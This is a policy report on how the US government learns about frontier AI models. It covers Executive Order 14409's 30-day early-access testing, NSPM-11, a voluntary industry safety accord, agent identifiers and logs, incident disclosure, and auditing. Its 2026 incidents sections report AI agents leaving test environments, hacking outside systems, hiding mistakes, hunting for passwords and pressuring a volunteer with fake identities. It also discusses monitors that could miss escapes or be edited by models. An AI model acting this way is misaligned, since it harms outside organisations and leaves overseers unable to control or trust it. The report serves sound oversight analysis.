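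The designation depends on cyber capability alone. A model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify. Its developer could still show it to CAISI under a testing agreement.

Under clause (b)(i), a developer can use the framework to ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model, so officials could hear of a dangerous model before it is finished. The NSA can test public models at any time, but it depends on developers to come forward with unreleased ones. Section 3 attaches no duty to the designation, so a developer that learns its model is covered may still keep the model to itself.

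Under clause (b)(ii), developers can then give the government access to a covered model for "up to 30 days" before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners". A company that offered three days would still be within the terms. The period ends when trusted partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does.

Claude Mythos Preview shows what difference a full 30-day period for government testing before release could make. Anthropic gave the model to its partners on 7 April, so the period would have begun on 8 March. Anthropic's staff had by then been using the model widely for 12 days, but officials would have had the model itself to test three weeks before 29 March, the date by which Anthropic was privately warning top officials. If Anthropic had kept the model for its own use, there would have been no release date to determine when the period began.

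The order leaves the framework to set the terms of access on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The terms on use could be especially important because the NSA breaks into foreign networks as well as protecting American ones, and a model that can take over a company's network would help with both. The order does not settle whether the agency may use a model in its own operations while it has the model for testing.

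The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems holding sensitive model details and data on cyber threats could become targets. It also expects participating companies to face more probing questions about their models' architecture, training data and red-team results. A company may therefore disclose much more than its model's test answers.

Under clause (b)(iii), the developer and the government together select the trusted partners that will get early access, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure. Anthropic had chosen the partners for Mythos Preview itself. Officials may know better than a software company which electricity operator or payment system most needs early access. However, early access to a powerful model is also commercially valuable, and the order gives no criteria for choosing among companies that want it.

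The last clause, (c), says that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. If officials find something alarming during the 30 days, they cannot use section 3 to stop the release. But the clause limits only section 3, and another part of the order preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. Later in June the government used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market.

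Section 2 of the order covers what agencies do once a capable model exists. It directs the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators, which would coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute patches. CISA must also help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. This would be a considerable change, since CISA itself had no access to Mythos Preview in April. It is unclear who will pay for these efforts. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order relies on existing appropriations and that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

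### From 90 days to 30

In May, Trump abruptly called off the signing of an earlier version of the order. He explained on 21 May that he did not want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead", meaning the American lead in AI (binarybreakaway, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, 2026). Earlier drafts had set the period of early access at 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The order he signed on 2 June asked for 30. Defense One reported the signing under the headline *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

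Companies would have had a strong reason to refuse a voluntary request to hold back a product for 90 days, because rivals may catch up within a few months. But the shorter 30-day period limits what testers can do. UK AISI's first two levels of testing fit into 30 days, since they take two to four weeks together, but its third level, which brings in outside experts or human trials, takes several more weeks and does not fit.

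The loss is smaller than it looks because human trials matter most for biological risks, and the order covers only cyber capability. Cyber tests can also be short: GPT-6 Astra's median run on UK AISI's hardest cyber range took less than two days. Testers often get much less than 30 days, and UK AISI had four days with GPT-6.2 Astra. A full 30 days would be more than testers usually get, but the order sets no minimum.

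According to the Congressional Research Service, the system could also miss a dangerous model if major developers decline to take part or if officials define covered models too narrowly. Neither problem depends on how long the review lasts.

### What NSPM-11 adds

On 5 June President Trump signed a memorandum on how military and intelligence agencies should buy and use AI. It replaced an October 2024 memorandum in which President Biden had made CAISI's predecessor the main government contact for voluntary testing. The new memorandum, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), treats developers mainly as suppliers. Agencies must give national security staff access to the most advanced models without delay, and must buy from several companies so that they do not depend on one.

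Under the memorandum, agencies must also ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can disable or degrade an AI system the military depends on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. This amounts to a duty to disclose, because a supplier that wanted to replace a model in a military system with a newer version, or retrain it to refuse certain requests, would have to tell the government first. Such a clause would bind any company that signed the contract, unlike the requests in Executive Order 14409, but it would not give the government information about models the agencies do not use.

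Agencies must also, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that have repeatedly shown a pattern of conduct that conflicts with the memorandum's policies. The rule extends to subcontractors. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year, for purposes that include testing a model or sharing intelligence about threats, and must report each one to the White House within 30 days. An exception could let an agency keep examining a company's models after it had stopped buying them. The NSA's use of Mythos Preview in April, despite its parent department's objections to Anthropic, was a similar case.

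The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) expects agencies to turn the memorandum's policies into contract requirements. The memorandum does not list refusing to join the early-access framework as a reason to end a contract, but its policies are broad and call for "deep, proactive partnerships with industry". A company with large defence contracts might decide that refusing early access was not worth the risk.

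NSPM-11 also offers companies help. It gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the director of national intelligence and the NSA until 3 October to develop partnerships with willing companies to protect the companies' most advanced technology. Officials may share intelligence about threats, help vet staff, take part in red-team exercises and improve the security of data centres. One stated aim is to stop malicious distillation, in which a rival trains a model on the outputs of a better one. An official who helps a company protect its weights will probably learn who can copy them and where the defences are weak, and the company has a reason to be frank because it wants the help.

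### The August framework

Officials had finished the framework by early August and reviewed it with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 3 and 4 August, according to *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the government did not publish it. Goryachev writes that the framework follows the order closely: companies may submit advanced models for up to 30 days of testing against a classified threshold, and the government accepts terms on confidentiality, security, insider risk and intellectual property.

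Goryachev's account counts the 30 days back from public release, while the order counts them back from release to trusted partners. Suppose a company plans to give a model to its partners on 1 March and to the public on 1 May. Under the order, officials could have it from 30 January. If the framework counts from public release, they might have to wait until 1 April, a month after the partners. Goryachev may have used loose wording, but outsiders can't tell without the framework's text.

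Companies gave the government early access to models before the framework was ready. OpenAI worked closely with officials before it launched GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google announced on 21 July that officials had received early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model, Fortune reported. The framework formalized what the largest companies were already doing, but it is harder to know whether it persuaded others to join them.

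### The Super Intelligence accord

By September the government had a new worry about accidents during development, which a review shortly before release does not address. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got from a test environment onto the internet and into other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

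On 29 September Trump and six executives signed a two-page document, one page of which is signatures. Elon Musk signed for xAI, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google and Mark Zuckerberg for Meta. The sixth was Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of the text and gives its title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI but did not sign. Meta and Nvidia signed, although neither had such an agreement in May.

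Trump signed an executive order the same day, but it concerns vocabulary, directing federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", Mascellino reports.

The following week Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Its job includes contacting AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The accord had set no dates, but on 3 December the task force met the companies and the White House published deadlines, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). Stan lists Musk's company as SpaceX.

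| What each company promised in September | Dates agreed in December |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it acts as its developer intends) during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and that keep models from breaking into other systems | Announce a roadmap and timeline by 31 December 2026. Have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027. |
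| An internal team that checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. No date for finishing an audit. |
| An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors and makes sure the company fixes problems | Aim to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

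The accord applies earlier in a model's development than Executive Order 14409, because the controls have to operate during training. It also covers biological and chemical risks, which the order's threshold leaves out. But each company designs its own controls and sets its own minimum standards, so an auditor could find that the controls work as intended even if the company's standards are low. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to establish common standards, which could reduce this problem.

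The accord creates no regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). According to the accord's text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball quotes Zuckerberg describing the measures as "a start" and found no announced means of enforcement.

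Trump also argued that it is very hard for outsiders to "get into these models" because they are so complex. But CAISI had already assessed dozens of models, and four of the companies that signed the accord have agreed to let it test theirs.

### What the government itself will see

The accord entitles the government to very little information. Under its fourth commitment, a company's internal teams and outside auditors report to a committee of the company's own board. Neither the four commitments nor the December deadlines require a company to send an audit to the task force, CAISI or any other agency. Officials will see the roadmaps the companies announce and hear whatever executives choose to tell the task force.

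The arrangement resembles the way companies listed on a stock exchange check their accounts. Managers run the controls, an internal audit team tests them, an outside firm examines them and a committee of directors oversees the work. Clayton would know that system well from chairing the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator, from 2017 to 2020. But a listed company must file its auditor's opinion on its accounts with the regulator, and anyone can read it. The government might not find out if an AI auditor told a company's directors that its monitors had missed most of a model's attempts to break out.

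Some of the auditors' work may appear in the transparency reports that California's SB 53 requires, where federal officials could read it. A company could also write its promises under the accord into its SB 53 framework. California's attorney general could then sue if the company broke them, which no federal official can do under the accord.

The government will learn much more from its own tests. Under the testing agreements and the August framework, officials can run the model and compare its results with the developer's claims. They have no similar way to check the controls the accord promises. For example, they cannot test whether a monitor would notice a model leaving its test environment at night. The task force could ask for the audit reports at its next meeting with the companies, and a company that refused would at least have to explain why.

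### One model's path through the system

The table follows a model from training to use, assuming that a large developer trains it with more than 10^26 operations and takes part in the whole voluntary system. "Law" marks a legal duty on the developer. "Request" marks a step the developer may decline, even if it has promised to take it. "Unknown" marks a point that no public document settles.

| When | Step | Status |
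|---|---|---|
| During training | The company's controls watch for dangerous capabilities and break-ins | Request |
| During development | The company asks whether the model is a covered frontier model | Request |
| After that request | The director of the NSA applies the classified threshold. The level of the threshold and the time a decision takes are secret. | Unknown |
| When staff start using the model | The company sends California a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months | Law |
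| Up to 30 days before partners get the model | Federal officials receive access under the order's terms | Request |
| Before public release | CAISI tests the model, perhaps with its safeguards removed | Request |
| If the tests reveal a serious danger | Officials decide how to respond | Unknown |
| Before partners get the model | The company and the government choose the partners | Request |
| Between partner release and public release | Partners look for flaws and repair them, for a period that the order does not set | Unknown |
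| On public release | The company publishes a transparency report under California law | Law |
| After public release | CAISI may test the model again | Request |
| On no fixed date | An external auditor assesses the company's controls and reports to the board | Request |
| Within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident | The company reports it to California | Law |

The most serious gap is in the middle of the table. Officials may have the model for a month, find that it can hack into power companies, and still have no authority under the order to delay its release. They could warn the power companies, ask the developer to wait, or use another law. The developer cannot know beforehand which they will choose, so it might hesitate to hand over a model with its safeguards off.

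All three legal duties in the table come from California and depend on the 10^26 threshold. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 fell below it. Such a model could go through every step marked "request" and none marked "law", so what the federal government learned about it before release would depend entirely on whether Anthropic chose to take part.

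## How can a government see how advanced AI is used?

Federal testing in the United States mostly takes place in the weeks before a model's release, and it shows what the model can do with the tools the testers gave it. After release, customers connect the model to other software, train it further and run many copies at once. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024), a paper about AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision, points out that testers can't anticipate all of this.

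OpenAI gave some staff a model trained to work on a single task for a long time, and the model failed in ways that the company's earlier tests had missed, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The company paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures and began monitoring the model's whole sequences of actions before restoring access for a limited number of staff.

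### Use inside the company

A review tied to release does not cover models that a company keeps for internal use. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. Two months earlier, Rosen and Covino had warned that testing of internal models was "voluntary and uneven".

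Even when a company plans a release, the review may come late. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research the model works in a sandbox, a closed computing environment. Once staff start using it for ordinary work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal systems, according to a Japanese news summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI regards this as a large change in risk, and it happens before the public gets the model.

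A useful report on a developer's internal use of AI would start with the tasks the AI is given. It should also give the number of agents working on each task, since a developer's own projects can be larger than anything its customers run. OpenAI, for example, once had 10,000 agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids.

The disclosure should then list what the models have permission to read, change and contact. An official would particularly want to know whether a model can edit the code that trains its successor or the software that monitors it. A model that can only read code might leak it, but one that can change the monitoring software could leave the company unaware of later failures.

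The share of research that AI does is harder to report, because a model might write 90% of a company's code while people still choose every experiment. Officials would learn more from separate figures for writing code, choosing experiments and approving results than from a single percentage. The company would have to use the same definitions every quarter, or a rise might only reflect a new way of counting.

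A developer's report to the government should describe its safeguards and how well they work. OpenAI monitors all internal use of its frontier models and tests their alignment before they leave the sandbox. Staff who use its coding assistant must normally also run a checker that sends risky actions back to them for review. An official would want to know how many alerts these safeguards raised, how many were false and how long the company took to stop a real problem.

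Much of this paperwork may already exist. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, goes further and argues that structured safety documentation should be required to continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. An agency could ask for a copy of this documentation. The request would not have to depend on a compute threshold, since the company's older safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, has none, according to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. California already requires large developers to send it summaries of their risk assessments of internal use, but only for models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

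Rosen and Covino recommend that CAISI negotiate agreements to test internal models. They would also extend its work to loss of control, the automation of AI research and the effectiveness of safeguards. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, would combine CAISI's findings with classified intelligence and pass warnings to CISA and other defenders. Developers could refuse to take part, but CAISI already has agreements with several of them that it could extend to internal models. Testing would then need to be triggered by something other than release, and the best trigger seems to be the day a model leaves the sandbox for staff use.

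### OpenAI's autumn pause

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to have no internet access sent questions to a public chatbot during training. 日本時事新聞 reports that the company's monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began looking into it three minutes later, but the work did not stop for another two and a half hours. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added two independent barriers. It has since built a central control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

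The public learned of the incident and the pause from an OpenAI technical report on Friday 25 September, five days after the incident and with almost a week of the pause left. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) described the report the next day. The November document came eight weeks after the report and set the incident in the context of the company's wider safeguards. It has not been established when OpenAI told officials, or whether any of them knew before 25 September.

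OpenAI had been slower to disclose its earlier pause. It stopped some training for two weeks in late July but didn't announce this until 18 August, after the pause was over. Officials who hear about a pause while it is under way can ask whether other developers have the same weakness and whether the agents reached anyone else's systems. The second question mattered in September, because the research firm Transluce had found evidence that an OpenAI agent might have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September.

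### What misuse reports reveal

A developer can often see what customers ask its model to do. For two and a half years, OpenAI has published reports on customers' misuse of its models. The latest, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (8 October 2026), covers one Russian and one Iranian influence campaign.

The Russian operators ran a supposed research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. They recruited local people who apparently did not know who they were working for, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). The operators used ChatGPT to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of the false claims spread widely enough to draw official denials. But they mostly used the chatbot to write reports to an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI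 Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

An intelligence agency would normally have to intercept messages or recruit a source to read the reports that operators of influence campaigns write for their bosses. Huo (2026) noted in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* that these reports helped to expose campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia. The reports are weak evidence of a campaign's success, because operators have good reason to exaggerate. Denials and fact-checks are better evidence, because people outside the campaign produce them.

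The Iranian operators pitched articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran under the names of seven fake journalists. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. The earliest dates from July 2025, so the public heard about the campaign 15 months after it began. The company did not name the outlets, so readers of the public report cannot check which articles to distrust. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI shared information on both cases with the relevant authorities, but does not say which authorities or when.

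Misuse reports are incomplete because the developer decides which customers to investigate, which cases to publish and how much to reveal. The developer also sees only its own service. If the Russian operators had written their reports with a downloaded model on their own computers, OpenAI would have seen nothing. A company that investigates thoroughly may also publish more cases, and a government that counted them could easily conclude that the problem was specific to that company's products.

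### Identity checks by cloud providers

Someone who downloads an open-weight model needs no account with its developer, but may still have to rent computers. The cloud provider could then be the only company able to notice a large operation. Chan and colleagues suggest that these providers could help oversee agents that run on large amounts of compute, including agents that people build themselves to avoid a developer's checks.

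In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identities of their foreign customers and report any who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not finished the rule when President Biden left office a year later. Under the rule, officials would have learned which foreign customers were training such models, but an attacker who only ran someone else's model would not have triggered a report.

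Identity checks have other limits. A name and a payment card show who opened an account but not what runs on it, and a customer can use a front company or a stolen identity. Russian and Iranian operators both got around OpenAI's location blocks with virtual private networks, which disguise a user's location. An identity document check would have been harder to get past than a location check. Even with identity checks, small operations could run on privately owned machines.

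Providers may learn more by sharing information. Rosen and Covino propose an exchange in which the main AI and cloud companies would jointly detect and disrupt hostile cyber agents. For example, a developer might recognise suspicious instructions while a cloud provider sees the same customer's machines contacting hundreds of power companies. Neither company could be sure of an attack from its own records alone.

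### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

Chan and colleagues examine three kinds of measures for agents. Each depends mostly on the deployer, the company that runs the agent for its users and so can see all of its inputs and outputs.

An agent identifier shows that an AI agent took an action, and may show which agent it was. It can be a watermark in an image or a line of text attached to a request to another company's software. A bank receiving a payment request could see that it came from an agent and refuse agents that do not meet its security standards. The identifier may also point to an "agent card" that lists the agent's user, developer, permissions, tools and test results. If people complained to a financial regulator about a scam, the regulator could use the identifier on the transactions to find the agent's card, then ask the deployer to investigate or shut the agent down.

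Designers have to decide which of an AI agent's actions carry an identifier, who can see it and whether it is unique to that agent. A general label is enough to count how often agents work in hospitals or banks, but finding the person behind a scam requires a unique identifier, and cryptography may be necessary to stop anyone from forging it. People who run their own agents can leave the identifier off, and users can often remove watermarks.

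Real-time monitoring checks an agent's actions as they happen, usually with other software because people can't keep up. It works best for clear rules, such as a spending limit or a ban on sending out personal data. It can also flag an agent that is gaining unusual influence, for example by starting many other agents or buying a lot of computing power, and pause it until the user confirms the instruction. A deployer can spot some dangers only by looking at several agents together. One agent that moves money quickly may be harmless, but thousands doing so at once could overload a payment system.

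Unlike monitoring, activity logs require the deployer to keep records. Logs can hold an AI agent's instructions, its actions and the replies from other companies' software, in full or in summary. After an incident, investigators can use them to tell whether the user gave a harmful order or the agent went beyond a harmless one. If the deployer keeps them long enough, logs also help with damage that builds up slowly, as when a hiring agent rejects good candidates for years.

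| Measure | What a government could learn | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | Which agent acted, and whom to ask about it | The user runs an agent without one |
| Real-time monitoring | That an agent is breaking a clear rule now | Nobody can recognise the harm at the time |
| Activity log | What happened before and after an incident | The deployer kept no log, or deleted it too soon |

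*Governing AI Agents* (2025) observes that an agent can record its own work automatically, which may make its actions easier to trace than a human employee's. But agents are too fast and too numerous for traditional monitoring. Rosen and Covino want CAISI to write logging standards for agents in high-stakes work, and CISA to write standards that would let federal agencies recognise and revoke one another's agent identifiers. The government could then try the system on its own agents before asking companies to adopt it.

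### Privacy and surveillance

People give agents access to their email, bank accounts and files, so logs of what an agent does can reveal a lot about its user's life. Chan and colleagues warn that governments or deployers could abuse such logs for surveillance. Agents may make surveillance easier because one company sees the activity of millions of users, which a government agency would otherwise have to piece together from many places.

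Businesses also object to logging, since logs may contain their trade secrets. By early 2024, several cloud providers offered some customers language models without long-term logs. Google's version kept records for 72 hours, so an investigator who learned of an attack four days later would have found no record of it there. European data protection law may also treat AI agents' logs as personal data and limit what companies can keep.

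Chan and colleagues reply that governments rarely need every detail. An official who wants to know how far hospitals rely on agents can use totals. A company can protect individuals further with differential privacy, which adds a small random number to each total so that the published figure would look almost the same with or without any one person's records. If agents made 40,000 requests to hospital systems in a month, an error of ten either way would not matter to a health official, but it could hide whether a particular patient's agent made a request.

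Totals don't help an agency find an attacker. Chan and colleagues suggest that an agency looking for one request named records only about specific users, and only if it shows a compelling need or gets approval from an independent adjudicator. They also suggest collecting more information where the risk is higher. The US regulator of commodity futures, for instance, collects identifying information about traders whose transactions exceed a set amount. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) mentions another option, in which researchers give agents test tasks and study those records instead of real users' records. This protects privacy well, but as with other testing, the invented tasks may not resemble what customers do.

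Limits on government access to records work only if the government obeys them, and a later government can change them. Stored records can also leak. Real-time monitoring without storage carries less of this risk than logging, so it seems the better default for ordinary customers, with detailed logs kept for agents that can move large sums of money or control important machinery.

### The incidents of 2026

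In the summer and autumn of 2026, several organisations admitted that their AI agents had acted against outside systems. These cases show how incident reporting worked when developers largely decided what to report.

On 5 July, OpenAI began treating trouble on one of its internal services as a security incident. According to Kahn, it discovered the attack on Hugging Face on 20 July and moved to stop it that day. It disclosed its role that month and published a full report on 26 August. METR, an AI safety research group, and Redwood Research published independent investigations. OpenAI later acknowledged dozens more incidents, some of which affected government websites in the United States and Australia, making those governments victims as well as possible recipients of a report.

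OpenAI did not disclose another incident until outsiders found it. Its agents had written about 17,000 posts on a German software developers' wiki that had received some 20 edits in the previous decade. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published the story on 4 September, and OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks and kept quiet while they dealt with Hugging Face.

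On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for reporting model misalignment, along with six more cases. In these cases, models hid mistakes, looked for passwords they were not supposed to have and uploaded files to public websites. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported that the earliest case dated from October 2025, so the public heard about it 11 months later. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* says the company observed all six in the previous six months, which suggests that it took months to notice the oldest one.

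Under the framework, any employee can propose a case for disclosure. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, especially those involving other organisations, have no fixed deadline. The company published its report on the 20 September incident, an early trial of the system, within five business days. The lack of a deadline for complex cases is a serious weakness, because a government would want to hear quickly about an attack on another organisation.

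The UK AISI case is unusual because the government's own testers were responsible. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in a cyber test took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, in ten of 122 test runs, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. In the worst case, an agent used fake identities to press a volunteer to accept harmful code into a public software project, but the volunteer refused. The institute found no resulting harm.

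The institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July, three days after the first actions, and stopped all the test runs within about an hour. Before publishing its account, the institute alerted GitHub, which hosted the project, worked with it to notify the users involved, and contacted other affected parties. It also planned an outside review by METR and published a further analysis on 23 October. Reporting duties in California and the EU fall on developers, so they would not have required the institute to report the incident. Governments that test models with the safeguards off should accept a similar duty.

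| Incident | Who made it public | How late |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | OpenAI disclosed its role in July | At most 11 days after it discovered the attack, and five weeks for the full report |
| OpenAI's agents post on a German wiki | Outside researchers | Weeks after OpenAI's leaders reportedly knew |
| Six further cases at OpenAI | OpenAI | Up to 11 months after the event |
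| OpenAI's agent contacts a public chatbot | OpenAI | Five days after the event |
| Agents in a UK AISI test target real people | UK AISI, after telling GitHub | Detected three days after the first actions, published later |

In early August, Meta reported that a model it was developing had hacked an outside system after an independent testing company set up the test wrongly, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). In Anthropic's incidents, the models had internet access by mistake and so did not technically escape a sandbox, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes. The agents in the UK AISI test did not escape one either, because they had internet access on purpose. A rule that required reports only of escapes would miss all of these cases. A better rule would require a report whenever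 an agent acts on someone else's system without permission, however it got there.

Such a rule would also cover the German wiki. OpenAI has said it lacks a clear standard for reporting such misbehaviour. The Next Web points out that the company had signed the EU's Code of Practice, but agrees that a disused wiki full of posts does not fit well into any of the Code's incident categories. Reports under the Code go to officials in confidence, so the AI Office may have known about the Hugging Face attack before the public did. OpenAI says it is working with dozens of government agencies but has not said whether the AI Office is among them.

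Officials can also investigate after the fact. Fifteen US states demanded that evidence about the Hugging Face attack be preserved, and California's attorney general is reportedly investigating. Investigators will need detailed logs, which exist only if OpenAI chose to record them months earlier.

### Military and intelligence use

Governments are also customers of AI developers, and their most sensitive uses are the hardest to see. When an agency runs a model on a classified network, the developer usually can't read the instructions or monitor the results. The agency holds any logs, and the developer's misuse reports will not cover what agency staff do.

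Civilian federal agencies in the United States publish inventories of their AI uses at least once a year. An inventory can show, for example, that an agency uses AI to sort benefit claims. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not have to list their individual uses, and other agencies can leave out national security systems. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so the AI Office cannot use the Act to learn about them.

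The Biden memorandum that NSPM-11 replaced came with a framework that partly filled this gap within the US government. The framework banned some uses of AI, identified others that needed extra scrutiny and set minimum safeguards. It also required agencies to list their high-impact uses each year for the president's national security adviser. NSPM-11 provides no such framework, according to *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) by EPIC, a privacy advocacy group. EPIC also objects that NSPM-11 refers to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", although constitutional protections extend to many noncitizens.

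Congress's intelligence committees and the agencies' inspectors general can still examine classified programmes. US law requires the president to keep the committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. But they may hear about an activity as a surveillance programme or a weapons purchase and learn little about the AI model it uses. Without a list of AI uses, they have to know what to ask for. They must also argue case by case about whether a use is acceptable if there is no list of banned uses.

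Agent identifiers could help a government see how AI agents are used. Rosen and Covino recommend that the Pentagon and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence adopt them on their own networks, mainly to control permissions and detect compromised agents. An inspector general could then ask for a list of every agent with access to Americans' communications and read the logs of a few. Those records would stay classified, so the public would have to rely on whatever summary the inspector general was allowed to publish.

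## How can officials check what they are told and keep it confidential?

A developer's report may be false, or it may be accurate but leave out the worst result. An honest and complete report puts a model's dangerous abilities and the company's defences in one document, which a foreign intelligence service would like to steal. The more thoroughly officials check a report, the more they and their experts have to see, and the more a leak would reveal.

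### Lessons from nuclear plants, chemical sites and hospitals

Other industries have decades of experience checking what companies say about themselves. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compared US security rules for nuclear power, chemicals, health care, electricity, payment cards, cloud services and defence contracting. They also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. They found that a system of rules works poorly if any of four elements is weak.

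| Element | A failure in another industry | A similar failure in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership and capacity | The health department lost 30% of its investigators between 2010 and 2023 while data breaches rose | A testing body has too few staff to test every major model |
| Security requirements | Officials left cyber guidance for chemical sites unchanged for over a decade | A compute threshold misses newer, more efficient models |
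| Verification | Some scanning tools missed known flaws, so insecure payment firms received certificates | An auditor approves a monitor without trying to evade it |
| Enforcement | Some electricity companies did not fully follow voluntary standards, and Congress added penalties in 2005 | A company breaks a voluntary promise and pays nothing |

The study's clearest lesson is that officials should not rely on companies to assess themselves. The health department at first relied mainly on self-assessment by hospitals and insurers. When it began auditing a sample, it found that many lacked basic protections for patients' records. The Defense Department also let contractors assess their own cybersecurity, until audits in 2019 found that some lacked multifactor authentication, the extra login step that many people use for email. Many of these contractors now need an outside assessment. The companies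 may have sincerely believed they were following rules they had misunderstood, so officials need to check honest AI developers too.

RAND could not determine which rules prevented the most thefts or attacks, because little data on security outcomes is public. It also interviewed few current employees of AI companies. Frontier AI rules would have the advantage of covering only a handful of organisations, compared with more than a million under the health rules. RAND's strictest option would turn CAISI into a regulator with its own inspectors and have NSA or CISA specialists try to break into developers' networks. RAND expects this option to give the best protection against foreign governments and to cost the industry the most.

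### Who can check a report

An authorised expert is someone the government allows to see and check a developer's confidential information. The expert may work for an agency, a government-funded research centre or an approved private auditor, and must have technical skill, permission to see the material and no stake in the result. Few people meet all three requirements. In January 2026, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues estimated in *Frontier AI Auditing* that specialist non-profits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety. Many of the other people with the right skills work for the developers.

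Relying on a company's own staff to check what it tells officials is risky. Brundage and colleagues give the example of the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed, killing 346 people. Boeing had come to certify 96% of the plane's parts itself, through employees who were supposed to represent the aviation regulator. In internal surveys, 39% of respondents reported undue pressure from managers and 29% feared consequences for raising safety concerns.

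#### Government testers

CAISI and UK AISI can catch a developer that understates what its model can do, but their tests reveal little about whether the company follows its own safety rules. Taxpayers fund both bodies, but they rely on developers for access to models. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* argues that CAISI's evaluations may be rigorous but are not independent of industry influence. As long as access is voluntary, a tester that publishes a harsh result may get less time with the company's next model. Governments also struggle to match private salaries, and Ziosi and colleagues concluded that California still needs to get better at evaluating models.

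#### Auditors paid by the developer

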